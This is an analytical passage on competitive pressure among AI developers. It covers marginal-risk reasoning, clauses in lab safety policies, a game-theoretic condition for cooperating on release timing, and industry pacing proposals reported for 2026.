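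Suppose two companies hold equally capable models, and there is a 10% chance of a disaster once the public can use either one. Each company thinks the other is 90% likely to release, so it concludes that its own release matters only in the remaining 10% of cases and adds a 1% risk. If both find 1% acceptable, both release, and the public faces the full 10%. Each company's arithmetic is correct, but each took the other's decision as given when the other was making the same calculation.

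Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If ten companies release systems one after another and each raises the existing risk by 5%, the total risk rises by 63%, even though each company can truthfully say that it added only 5%.

A safer product can reduce accidents by replacing a rival's worse one, but the effect depends on where its customers come from as well as on what each product can do. Suppose a rival's booking agent leaks a passport number once in 1,000 bookings and ours does so once in 5,000. If 100,000 bookings move from the rival to us, there will be 80 fewer leaks. But if our launch also attracts 400,000 bookings that people would otherwise have made by hand without any leaks, it will cause 80 new leaks, cancelling the benefit. A company that claims its product will reduce accidents in this way should therefore count how many of its users are new to such products.

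### Marginal risk in company policy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as updated in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework covers this in its section on marginal risk, and the announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, also describes it. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to find that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

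Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. Its conditions are better than an unlimited right to match the least careful company, and the promise to announce any change would at least let outsiders object. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the overall risk had risen. If five companies had the same clause, one careless release could allow all five to relax their requirements, and each could conclude that it was adding little to the overall risk.

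Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI uses a fixed baseline. It rates a model's biological capability as High if the model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. A dangerous model released by someone else in 2026 therefore doesn't make OpenAI's next model look less dangerous. A company could use a fixed baseline for safeguards too, and record separately how much risk others have already created.

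The clause may not survive OpenAI's rewriting of the framework, though the company was still using the framework on 1 September to classify GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival that skipped such monitoring would avoid that expense, which is the kind of pressure the clause was written to address.

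Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Karnofsky's dilemma is one defence of this change: if a careful company stops while a less careful one is close behind, the pause may only change who takes the risk. But the pressure to release too early is strongest in a close race, so the new policy removes the pledge when it would have restrained the company most. If two companies both follow the policy and neither has a significant lead, neither pauses. Each company also judges its own lead and can easily underestimate it, because it doesn't know what its rivals have in-house.

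### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues ask when competing companies will invest enough in safety even though each could gain by cutting corners. Applied to two booking companies that can wait or release, their rule is that a company should wait if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *p* is the developer's confidence that its rival will wait, *a* is the developer's profit if both wait, *b* is its profit if it alone waits, *c* is its profit if it alone releases, and *d* is its profit if both release. Cooperation becomes more likely as *p*, *a* and *b* rise and as *c* and *d* fall. The last column of the table below gives examples for our company's market.

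| Condition | Change | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | An outsider confirms that the rival is still testing |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Business customers pay more for tested agents |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Large customers postpone long contracts until both agents are ready |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | A court fines a company that releases without testing |
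| Shared downside | *d* falls | Both companies expect strict regulation after an accident |

In the example where the early firm keeps 75% of the market, our company should wait if it is at least 69% confident that the rival will wait too. A penalty for early release equal to 5% of a period's profit would lower that threshold to 28%. With a 90% share and no penalty, our company would earn more by releasing early even if it were certain that the rival would wait. Companies therefore mainly need reassurance about their rivals in the 75% case, but in the 90% case they need someone who can enforce an agreement to wait.

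According to Askell and colleagues, a close contest makes cooperation harder because companies have more to gain from breaking an agreement. Repeated contests make it easier, since a company that cheats this year has to deal with the same rivals next year. The paper also cites OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. That would be a very strong form of cooperation, but it depends on OpenAI accepting that a rival is both ahead and careful.

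Other industries have tried to regulate themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator oversees it and can impose meaningful penalties. They also stress that companies can agree on a level of safety and still compete on everything else. Antitrust law exists to stop agreements between competitors that hurt customers, so a joint promise to finish certain tests before launch should be easier to defend than a joint launch date.

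### Pacing proposals in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

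ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed a model of its own. His example shows that a company can hold back without an agreement, but not that companies will do so when a delay would mean losing the lead.

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits on capability, based partly on perplexity, that would stay in place until developers can better understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he considers this urgent because AI could drive fundamental advances in its own training methods as early as 2027 and outpace progress in monitoring and safety.

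A model that always gives the correct next token (a short piece of text) a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A limit might forbid developers to train a model below a certain perplexity. Developers can measure perplexity during training, before they know what the finished model can do, and the limit would cover models they never intended to sell. But perplexity depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both. A model might also gain dangerous abilities from later reinforcement learning without predicting text any better, which may be why Pachocki wants other measurements as well.

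The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Jakub Pachocki named neither the first limit nor a date for it. Sam Altman endorsed the idea of limits. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, he also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models of this kind and how to challenge one another's safety cases before the models are deployed.

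So far, companies have agreed on much less than their leaders have proposed:

| Measure | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| White House Accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September; Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI made separate promises; OpenAI named its first four assessors in November |
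| Common limits on capability | Pachocki proposed them and Altman supports them; no figure or date |
| Common rules for evaluating models and safety cases | Altman proposed them |

Donald Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development. The Straits Times reports that he may clash with the new Congress, in which the Democrats gained seats in November, and that some lawmakers want a Senate committee devoted to AI. His opposition matters because companies most need a government to enforce an agreement when each would gain by breaking it. A voluntary limit may hold while they all fear a race more than they want the lead, but it is less likely to survive a breakthrough that would give one company 90% of the market.

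### Whether one company's restraint changes what others do

Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment is the best example so far of one company's restraint spreading to another, but it is weak evidence. Both companies had just gone through months of incidents with their own agents and faced the same criticism, so OpenAI might have invited outside evaluators anyway. The evaluators also delay a release very little, if at all, and a company that agrees to this might not match a rival's decision to hold a system back for months.

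A better test would use delays. Each developer could deposit its planned release dates with a neutral body, such as a law firm, and update them every month. When one company unexpectedly postponed a launch, researchers could check whether its rivals kept to their deposited dates. Suppose companies normally miss their planned dates 30% of the time. If a rival's delay made no difference, the probability of their missing 12 or more of 20 dates after such a delay would be only about 0.5%.

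If companies tend to delay a launch after a rival does, researchers would have to separate two possible reasons. A company may feel less pressure to release, or the rival's failed test may have made it worry about its own system. A delay caused by something specific to one company, such as a fire at a data centre, gives rivals no information about the safety of their own systems, so if they slowed down after that too, they probably felt less hurried. If they slowed down only after safety failures, and then tested for the same fault, they were probably learning. Either result would favour restraint, but if rivals were learning, a company could achieve most of the effect by publishing its failed tests. If rivals always kept to their release dates or moved them earlier, a company that paused alone would mostly be falling behind.

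Our company doesn't have to wait for 20 such cases. It could promise to spend another month on tests if its rival does the same and lets an outsider confirm it. If the rival refuses, our company can decide as before. If the rival accepts, and a company that released early would keep no more than about 75% of the market, neither company gains by breaking the promise.
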